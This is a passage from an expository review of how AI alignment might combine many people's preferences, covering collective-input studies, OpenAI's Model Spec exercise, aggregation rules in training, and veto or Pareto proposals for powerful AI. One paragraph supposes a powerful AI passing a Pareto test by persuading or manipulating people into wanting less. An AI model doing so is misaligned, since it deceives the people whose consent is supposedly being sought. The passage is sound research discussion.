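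In the system Chooi and colleagues describe, participants see only four of the 64 statements the model writes. The system samples 16 statements, a model of each participant ranks them, and the Schulze method picks a winner. The system does this four times, then the real participants rank the four winners and the Schulze method picks the final statement. A participant whose model is wrong may therefore never see the statement they would have liked best.

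Schulze chooses any option that beats each of the others in a head-to-head majority vote. If four people from Large and one from Small used the machine to choose among the answers about basic income, A would win however much the fifth person disliked it. A group of five may also include no one from a small minority. If organisers draw five people at random from the running example's population, there is a 44 per cent chance that none belongs to Small and less than a 3 per cent chance that Small has a majority.

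Tessler and colleagues nevertheless found that minorities influenced the winning statements. They divided each group into a majority and a minority based on participants' initial answers to the question. They then converted each opinion and the winning statement into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and estimated which weighted mixture of opinions best reproduced the winning statement. Minority opinions had a weight well above zero.

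Chooi and colleagues point out that this holds only on average and guarantees the minority nothing in any particular discussion. They would replace the Schulze method with a rule based on the proportional veto core. A statement can also come close in meaning to a minority's opinion because it reports that opinion before siding against it, so a minority can influence the text without accepting it, and a veto depends on acceptance.

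A strict veto would be unusually easy to try here, because the machine already generates 16 statements and has a model of each participant. If each of five people independently accepted 80 per cent of statements, at least one of the 16 would satisfy all five more than 99 per cent of the time. Real opinions on a divisive question would overlap less, so such a statement would be harder to find.

### OpenAI's collective alignment exercise

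In August 2025 OpenAI reported a comparison of public opinion with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The participants' judgements later became CoVal. About a third of the participants lived in the US, and all could read English. Each ranked the responses to 5 to 20 prompts and explained the rankings.

OpenAI compared these rankings with the Model Spec by having a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the document's text. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

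An average of 80 per cent can hide a group that mostly disagrees. If 85 per cent of participants agreed with the document 87 per cent of the time and the other 15 per cent agreed only 40 per cent of the time, the average would be about 80 per cent. The model that did the ranking was also trained on human preference data, which may have biased its interpretation of the document towards popular opinion.

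OpenAI used two methods to look for changes that would close the gaps. In one, a reasoning model proposed new wording and tested whether it brought the model's rankings closer to the public's. In the other, a researcher read people's explanations and drafted changes by hand. The researcher noticed points the automated method missed, such as the value participants placed on recognising indirect signs of suicidal intent. However, having a researcher read every explanation won't work with many more people.

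The report gives one clear case of each relevant outcome, and the details are also in *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI. In one, OpenAI adopted a clarification about political persuasion. The old text permitted "general persuasive political content", and the new text permits content for a broad or unspecified audience, whatever the topic, politician or party. The new wording appears in the October version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025).

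OpenAI did not adopt two more ambitious proposals. Many participants wanted the model to tailor political content to particular people, but OpenAI declined because of the risk of large-scale targeted manipulation. A large share also wanted erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI said this matched its own intentions but needed more research and product work first. The October version still allowed erotica only in special contexts and prohibited political content designed to manipulate particular individuals or demographic groups.

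OpenAI made the final decision. It weighed public preferences against its safety policy, planned product changes and practical constraints, and said it would be less likely to change rules that were higher in the document's hierarchy. The ban on targeted political manipulation is at the top level, which neither users nor other developers can override. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that any employee can propose changes and that a broad set of internal stakeholders from different departments approves the final text. The public has no vote at that stage.

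In the first section's terms, this is a veto for one designated party. There is a reasonable argument for it here, because participants judged single responses to single prompts, and nobody asked them to consider what would happen if millions of people received tailored propaganda. Nor did the people such propaganda would target take part as a group. But a developer's veto protects those people only as long as the developer chooses to use it for that purpose.

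OpenAI also controlled the agenda. By its own account, it based the prompts on twelve principles in the February 2025 Model Spec that it thought people might reasonably dispute, so participants had little chance to object to any other rule. It focused on preferences that participants shared and left disagreements for later work. It didn't show participants the final proposals, so they couldn't say whether the new wording matched what they had meant.

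In one example in the October text, a man who describes himself as a 41-year-old father asks the model to change his mind about a candidate. Under the Model Spec, the model should decline to tailor its persuasion to him but still give relevant facts and general arguments for the other candidate. A flat refusal counts as a violation. OpenAI's hard limit therefore still requires a partial answer, the kind of fallback that people in the study by Zheng and colleagues disliked least.

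### Training on disagreement

Ali, Zhao and colleagues, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), varied the aggregation rule and measured its effect on trained models. They recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany. Each person rated five responses to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. The responses came from a small model without safety training, so that raters would see plenty of bad ones.

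About three raters scored each of the 1,761 different pairs of prompt and response, and their scores differed in 85 per cent of cases. Some of the variation followed demographic lines. Men rated responses as 18 per cent less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44 per cent more emotionally aware than White participants did. But agreement within each group was also modest, at 0.33 to 0.44 for toxicity on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A reward model for any of these groups would average over a lot of disagreement within the group.

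The researchers then prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways and trained seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on each version. The table shows how much the toxicity of the models' answers changed, compared with the same models without this training.

| What the researchers did with the ratings | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Kept all of them | −0.242 |
| Averaged them for each response | −0.229 |
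| Took the majority's rating | −0.158 |
| Took the first rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Kept only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Full consensus performed by far the worst. This appears to count against unanimity, but the condition differed from a group veto in important ways. It required raters to choose exactly the same point on a five-point scale, so two people who both found a response toxic, one slightly and one strongly, counted as disagreeing. It also applied to individuals rather than groups, and to training examples rather than outputs.

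Most importantly, the filter discarded most of the data. If raters disagreed about 85 per cent of responses, roughly 260 of the 1,761 were left, and those were probably the easy ones. The effect of training fell by about the same proportion, to 16 per cent of the effect of training on all the ratings, so the shortage of examples could explain most of the result. The model also learns nothing from examples without consensus, so it keeps its original behaviour on contested material. In effect, the filter defaulted to the reference model, which here had no preference training of this kind.

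The comparison between averaging and majority voting is more informative, because both reduce the ratings of a response to a single label. Averaging achieved about 95 per cent of the full effect and majority voting 65 per cent. If two raters find a response harmless and a third finds it extremely toxic, the third rating changes the average but not the majority label. With only three raters and five possible ratings, some responses also have no majority. A good part of what majority voting loses is therefore information about strong objections, which a veto is meant to preserve.

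When Ali and colleagues reduced the five-point scale to two points and dropped neutral ratings, the effect shrank from −0.242 to −0.198. So although a unanimity rule uses only yes-or-no verdicts, the reward models behind it would do better with finer ratings.

How ratings were combined mattered more than whose ratings the models learned from. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's, and the gap between keeping all ratings and keeping only the majority's was more than twice as large. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives'.

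However, lower toxicity scores don't show that any group found the trained models' answers more acceptable, because GPT-4o-mini did all the scoring. It agreed with human experts 85 per cent of the time, but it applies a single standard of toxicity, and the study's own raters disagreed about what counts as toxic. The sample also had too few conservatives and older people, and the prompts covered only one subject.

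### A simulated jury

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) combines people's preferences through an open vote instead of during training. Each person gets a personal reward model, which is a weighted mix of a few shared components. For each prompt, a language model writes several candidate answers, a jury of personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Outsiders can see how each reward model on the jury ranked the candidates.

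Freedman simulated the jurors in the experiment, setting their weights on six moral concerns, such as care, equality, authority and purity, by hand to resemble people of the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. From 20 comparisons per juror, the method learned personal reward models that ordered pairs of new answers correctly 86 to 91 per cent of the time. Accuracy is likely to be lower with real people, who are less consistent than simulated ones.

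Juries of 30 then chose answers to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft under four rules, none of which includes a veto: plurality, the Borda count, instant runoff (which repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first choices) and Copeland's method (which counts head-to-head majority wins). When all jurors came from one century, the four rules agreed in seven of nine cases. When the jury mixed centuries, they agreed on only one of three questions.

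Both times the voting rules disagreed, plurality and instant runoff picked the 16th-century jurors' favourite, while Borda and Copeland picked the 20th-century jurors' favourite. This is probably because the 16th-century jurors think much more alike than the others, so their first choices concentrate on one answer. A cohesive third of the jury can win this way even if the rest dislike its choice. The modern jurors, also a third of the jury, didn't get their favourite on any question under any rule. A veto wouldn't have given it to them, but it might have let them block the 16th-century jurors' answer on gender equality.

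The outcome also depended on which jurors happened to be drawn. Freedman drew each jury 200 times, and on the marriage question the mixed jury's most frequent winner under instant runoff won in only 41 per cent of the draws.

Freedman also addresses changes in people's values, which any system of group reward models will face. The remedy is to keep the shared components and regularly replace the oldest jurors with new recruits. If the population's values move by at most δ in each period and the jury includes recruits from the last ω periods, the jury's average lag is at most (ω − 1)δ/2, on top of errors from small samples and imperfect reward models. A longer window provides more jurors, but their values are more out of date. Outdated values are a particular problem with a veto, because a group can keep blocking answers that its current members would accept.

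### Which rule do models apply by default?

When two users ask a language model for a joint decision and the developer hasn't specified how to combine their preferences, the method is left to the model. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus on 2,000 such decisions, each with two users' ratings of five options. Half of the ratings were random numbers, and half were real people's film ratings from the MovieLens database, although those people had never tried to choose a film together.

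In 1,200 of the decisions, the option with the highest total rating (the weighted sum with equal weights) differed from the option whose lower rating was highest (the worst-off-group rule). The table shows how often each model recommended the option with the highest total, first when the prompt left the method open and then when the users told the model to choose a method. Nearly all the other recommendations matched the worst-off-group rule.

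| Model | Random ratings: left open | Random ratings: told to choose | Film ratings: left open | Film ratings: told to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96% | 79% | 56% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 44% | 53% | 27% | 41% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59% | 81% | 61% | 86% |

None of the three models consistently followed one rule. GPT-5.6 Sol almost always maximised the total with random ratings, but only slightly more than half the time with film ratings. Repeating an identical prompt changed the recommendation in 8 to 20 per cent of cases, depending on the model. All three models were able to apply either rule, and made no errors in 1,500 trials when the prompt named the one to use.

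In one of Du's cases, two users rate five options on a scale from 0 to 10. They rate option C at 1 and 9, and option D at 4 and 4. When told to choose a method, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen recommended C and Claude recommended D. If each user could veto anything rated below 3, only D would be left. Two of the three models therefore recommended an option that one user might well have blocked, and a developer who lets the model choose the method can't predict when that will happen.

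When the prompt left the method open, the models gave a single recommendation 93 to 98 per cent of the time and rarely mentioned that there was a choice of method. When the users said that the model shouldn't decide how to trade off their preferences, the models made only one recommendation in 3,600 responses to the conflicting cases. Instead, they explained which option each method would favour and asked the users to pick. That would be a useful fallback for two people choosing a restaurant, but it's less useful for a public question, where the stakeholders aren't in the conversation and the one user present would choose the rule for everybody.

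### What nobody has tested

The most obvious gap is that trials have not tested a strict group veto in a deployed model or measured how often the veto would make the model refuse in ordinary use.

It is also unknown whether a group's members would accept the outputs that their reward model rates as acceptable. A trial could test this by generating one set of candidates per prompt and randomly assigning either the unanimity rule or the highest average score as the way to choose the answer. Members of each group whose judgements were not used in training would then say whether they accept it. About 385 prompts would be enough to estimate the fallback rate to within 5 percentage points. Acceptance rates are harder to estimate because a random sample of 1,000 people would include only about 150 members of Small. The margin of error would be 8 points for that group and 4 for Large, so the trial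 would have to recruit extra people from the groups that the veto is meant to protect.

The fallback, which is the response the AI gives when stakeholder groups disagree, needs a separate trial. No experiment has let groups choose between a refusal, a neutral summary and a partial answer, knowing that the AI would give the chosen response whenever they disagreed.

No one has observed groups that knew they held a veto. Such groups might take time to work out how to exploit it, so in a short trial they might report honestly only because the trial ended before they learned which reported thresholds got them the outcome they wanted.

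## Could every person hold a veto over a powerful AI?

Some AI safety researchers have considered giving every living person a veto over an AI powerful enough to reshape the world. The test they usually propose is the Pareto improvement, a change that leaves nobody worse off than a baseline and somebody better off. If people judge for themselves whether they are worse off, this is a unanimity rule with about 8 billion voters, and the baseline serves as the acceptance threshold. The Center on Long-Term Risk uses the phrase "safe Pareto improvements" for a different idea, changes to how AI systems bargain that leave every party better off.

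### Dalrymple's proposal

David Dalrymple (davidad) proposed such a test in August 2023 in *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* still bases its catalogue of the field's problems on his list. Under his approach, called Safeguarded AI, people would keep a very capable AI isolated and use it only to produce plans for limited tasks, such as supplying clean water. Software would then check each plan against a formal specification of what must not happen.

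Dalrymple writes that interventions large enough to end the danger from unsafe AI should be "as close as possible to fair Pareto improvements for all citizens". Citizens would judge the improvement by their own standards, and the interventions would also have to do well on an impersonal measure of well-being. One practical reason he gives is that engineers and governments can work together more easily if nobody has to hide their goals.

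The list contains two baselines. To limit side effects, Dalrymple compares a plan with the status quo, "in which no powerful AI systems take any actions". To settle disagreements, he would look for a Nash bargaining solution whose disagreement point is a random dictator, meaning that if people can't agree, one person drawn at random decides. He later explained that this person could choose only among Pareto improvements over a world without superintelligence. Without that restriction, a random dictator would give great power to people who want to hurt others.

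### Bargaining power from threatened harm

The random-dictator baseline comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's moral parliament, a method for a person who is unsure which ethical theory is right. Delegates for each theory bargain as though a lottery will settle the vote. Eliezer Yudkowsky borrowed the method for coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), his proposal for what an extremely advanced AI should do if developers could reliably give it a complicated goal. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes an AI that would do what existing people would want if they knew what it knows, could think as fast as it does and understood themselves better, to the extent that most of them would agree. In the parliamentary version of CEV, the delegates represent people instead of theories.

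The lottery gives minorities some protection, as Thomas Cederborg explains in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*. If the delegates simply voted, a united 51 per cent could have the AI hurt the other 49 per cent, even if the majority barely cared about it. With a lottery the minority might win, so the majority has to offer it something. But people will also make concessions to avoid the chance that someone who wants to hurt them wins. Bostrom's original method hardly has this problem, because delegates for the ethical theories that one person finds plausible seldom want to harm each other.

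Suppose Bill and Steve share an AI that can hand out 10 units of resources. Each values a unit at 1 point, and a world without the AI is worth 0 to both. If they can't agree, a coin toss decides who commands the AI. If neither wants to hurt the other, each expects 5 points from the toss, and the only deal both would accept is an equal split.

Now suppose Bill also wants Steve to suffer. Hurting Steve is worth 2 points to Bill and would leave Steve with a score of −H. Bill then expects (10 + 2)/2 = 6 points from the toss, and Steve expects (10 − H)/2. In the cases below, Nash's solution gives Bill 5.5 + H/4 units and avoids the harm, because compensating Bill for not hurting Steve lowers Steve's score by less than the harm would.

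| Steve's score if Bill wins | Steve's expected score without a deal | Bill's units | Steve's units |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| −10 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| −14 | −2 | 9 | 1 |
| −18 | −4 | 10 | 0 |

Bill enjoys the harm equally in every row. He gains one more unit for every 4 points of extra harm, and he really would hurt Steve if he won. If Bill didn't care about resources, Steve would have to offer him something else, perhaps a milder form of suffering or the suffering of a third person.

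Yudkowsky acknowledged the problem in a note he added to the Arbital page in 2023. In his example, 1 per cent of people sincerely want to create Hell for everyone but themselves, and Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good. If every other dictator would give everyone Heaven, an ordinary person has a 99 per cent chance of Heaven, worth 1, and a 1 per cent chance of Hell, worth −100, for an average of −0.01. That is worse than getting nothing, so the 1 per cent can demand the entire future. Yudkowsky called this "more-than-sufficient reason" to abandon the baseline. He added that anyone who can't reliably spot the flaw, potentially including himself, isn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

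The size of the problem depends on how much easier it is to harm people than to help them. If Hell were only as bad as Heaven is good, the lottery would be worth 0.98, and the 1 per cent could extract at most 0.02 from everyone else. That assumption might be closer to the truth for artificial minds built to be happy, but relying on it would be reckless.

### Why nothing might pass

Dalrymple's restriction removes Bill's advantage by letting the winner of the toss choose only outcomes that leave nobody below 0. If Bill wins, he can take all 10 units but can't make Steve worse off than he would be without the AI. The toss is again worth 5 points to each of them, and they split the resources equally.

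Cederborg objects that among billions of people, no action would count as a Pareto improvement. His argument has four premises:

1. The AI may do something only if nobody considers the result worse than the baseline.
2. Everyone's preferences count, including preferences about other people and about the AI itself.
3. At least one person, the believer, thinks that a powerful AI has a duty to punish heretics. The believer would rather have no such AI than one that neglects this duty, whatever else it offers.
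4. At least one person whom the believer regards as a heretic would rather have no AI than suffer the punishment.

If the AI punishes the heretic, the heretic is worse off than the baseline, and if it doesn't, the believer is. Doing nothing also leaves the heretic unpunished, so the believer's veto rules out inaction too.

The first two premises define the rule, but people who speak of Pareto improvements rarely mean the second one literally. Cederborg notes that an economist who recommends a policy as a Pareto improvement ignores anyone who would object to it for making heretics' lives better. An AI that gives everyone a real veto can't ignore those objectors. Milder preferences can also rule out Pareto improvements. *Economics cannot isolate itself from political theory* (2017) cites a long line of research showing that people judge what they have against a reference point. If two neighbours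 care only about which of them is richer, nothing can help one without hurting the other.

The fourth premise is easy to accept, so the argument depends mostly on the third. Cederborg constructs the believer by combining common attitudes. Many people think that some failures of duty make a person unethical whatever good they do afterwards, and many care deeply about who holds power. If one person in a billion combined these attitudes in the required way, a population of 8 billion would have about a 1 in 3,000 chance of containing no such person.

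The believer must still be extraordinarily rigid, preferring a world without this AI even if somebody else's unsafe AI then kills everyone. Most people with harsh views about heretics already trade with heretics and live alongside them. But one exception is enough for the argument, and that person doesn't have to be hateful. In another of Cederborg's examples, two admirers of ancient Egypt each think that a powerful AI must rebuild a temple, but they want the same stones used for different temples. Either demand would be easy to meet alone, but each admirer would rather lose the stones in an accident than have the AI neglect this duty.

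The claim about inaction depends on the baseline. If the baseline is a world in which nobody built the AI, the believer can object to an idle AI because it exists and punishes no one. If the baseline is whatever happens when the AI exists but does nothing, inaction passes automatically. Cederborg replies that another believer might tolerate an AI that never acts, since it isn't in charge of anything, but object as soon as it does something other than punish. In that case the set of allowed actions contains only inaction, so the AI couldn't even supply clean water.

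### Ways to weaken the veto

One reply is that the believer might change their mind after learning more and reflecting, as CEV assumes people would. If one person in a million starts out as a believer and reflection persuades 99.9 per cent of them to give up the view, about eight believers would remain worldwide. This assumes that people change their minds independently, but a decisive argument might persuade all of them. Cederborg doubts that it would, because the believer holds a value rather than a mistaken factual belief. He also warns against choosing a method of reflection because it produces harmless people. He is right to worry, since a developer who adjusts the method until nobody objects has in effect abolished the veto.

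The AI could also compensate people who object. Suppose it can divide 20 cakes among ten people. Each person gains a point for every cake they get, but one of them, a fanatic, also loses a point for every cake the others get. If the fanatic gets 11 cakes and the others get one each, the fanatic gains 11 − 9 = 2 points and everyone else gains 1. So hostile preferences don't always rule out a Pareto improvement. However, if the tenth person weren't a fanatic, everyone could have had two cakes, so hostility is still rewarded with extra cake, although nobody falls below the baseline. Compensation also can't satisfy the believer, who refuses every offer.

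A powerful AI might also change what people want. According to a standard theorem in economics, under certain conditions a government can reach any efficient outcome by redistributing wealth and leaving the rest to markets. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) argues that the theorem may fail when AI systems can alter people's preferences through persuasion, manipulation or training. An AI could then pass a Pareto test by talking the believer into accepting less, which might be cheaper than compensation. To prevent this, the developer would have to judge each outcome by the preferences people had before the AI influenced them.

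Dalrymple's phrase "as close as possible" suggests a softer test that tolerates small losses. But the believer's loss is enormous by the believer's own standards. To call it small, the developer has to compare one person's loss with other people's gains, a comparison that a veto makes unnecessary. A simpler option is to ignore a small number of objectors. A threshold of 99.99 per cent would overrule a lone believer, but it would also let the AI override any 800,000 people, including an entire small nation. Cederborg adds that if the developer ignores people who refuse every offer, those who can barely be persuaded to accept one gain the most influence.

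The Arbital page argues instead that a definition of "helping" is wrong if it implies that nobody can help a large group of people, because one could at least feed those who are starving. It says the AI should leave a matter alone when people want different things, as with pizza toppings. This argument is a good reason to reject a strict veto for everyone, but rejecting the veto means accepting that the AI will sometimes overrule somebody.

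### Control over preferences about oneself

A narrower veto might avoid the deadlock. The Foresight Institute's *9. WELCOME NEW PLAYERS* proposes relying on voluntary interactions that each participant prefers, instead of a single ruling AI. Only the participants in an interaction can veto it, so the believer can't stop two heretics from trading with each other. A neighbour whose water the trade pollutes can't stop it either, unless some other rule protects them.

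Cederborg would give each person meaningful influence over whether the AI adopts a preference that refers to them, instead of a veto over what the AI does. He calls this the Self Preference Adoption Decision Influence (SPADI) feature. In one version, a preference about a person counts only if it expresses concern for that person's well-being or if that person would approve of counting it.

In the coin toss example, Bill's wish to hurt Steve would then drop out before the bargaining starts, and the two would split the resources equally. Bill also couldn't block something that helps Steve on the grounds that Steve deserves to suffer. Vetoes over outcomes can contradict each other, because Bill and Steve may each reject the only outcomes the other accepts. Control over preferences avoids that particular contradiction, since each person only removes some preferences.

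Cederborg uses a trivial habit to show how far this departs from doing what a group wants. Dave likes to crack his knuckles. Everybody else wants him to become someone who doesn't, and the AI could change him without side effects. An AI that carries out the group's will would change Dave, but one with the SPADI feature would leave him alone. Cederborg concludes that no version of CEV for humanity as a whole can have this feature, which he considers necessary but far from sufficient for a safe AI. His example assumes that nobody in the group cares about personal autonomy. A group that did care might choose to leave Dave alone, but he would then depend on the others continuing to care.

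Cederborg admits that the feature is underspecified, and it is often hard to say whom a preference is about. The believer demands that the AI not be the kind that lets heretics go unpunished, which is formally a preference about the AI. If the developer goes by wording, Bill can make his wish count by rephrasing it the same way. If the developer goes by consequences, almost every preference is about somebody. The location of a dam affects everyone downstream, and each of them could strike out the others' preferences about it until the AI had none left to act on. People can also be harmed through those they love. A wish to hurt Steve's daughter is about her, and she may be too young to exercise any control over it.

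The exception for well-being is also open to dispute, since a fanatic might sincerely believe that punishment will save Steve's soul. In the running example, Large rejected answer D, the advice on fasting while taking insulin, because it thought the advice too risky. If that objection reflects concern for the people who asked, it would count under this rule, and Small could still go without its answer.

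In 1970, the economist Amartya Sen showed that giving people control over their own affairs can even prevent a Pareto improvement. Suppose two people have one copy of a scandalous book. The first, a prude, would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it than let the second person do so. The second person's first choice is for the prude to read it, and their last choice is for nobody to read it. If each controls only their own reading, the prude declines and the second person reads the book, although both would have preferred the prude to read it. Cederborg's rule could avoid this outcome, because the prude could approve of counting the other person's preference. But once approval has value, people who have power over the prude outside the system have a reason to demand it.
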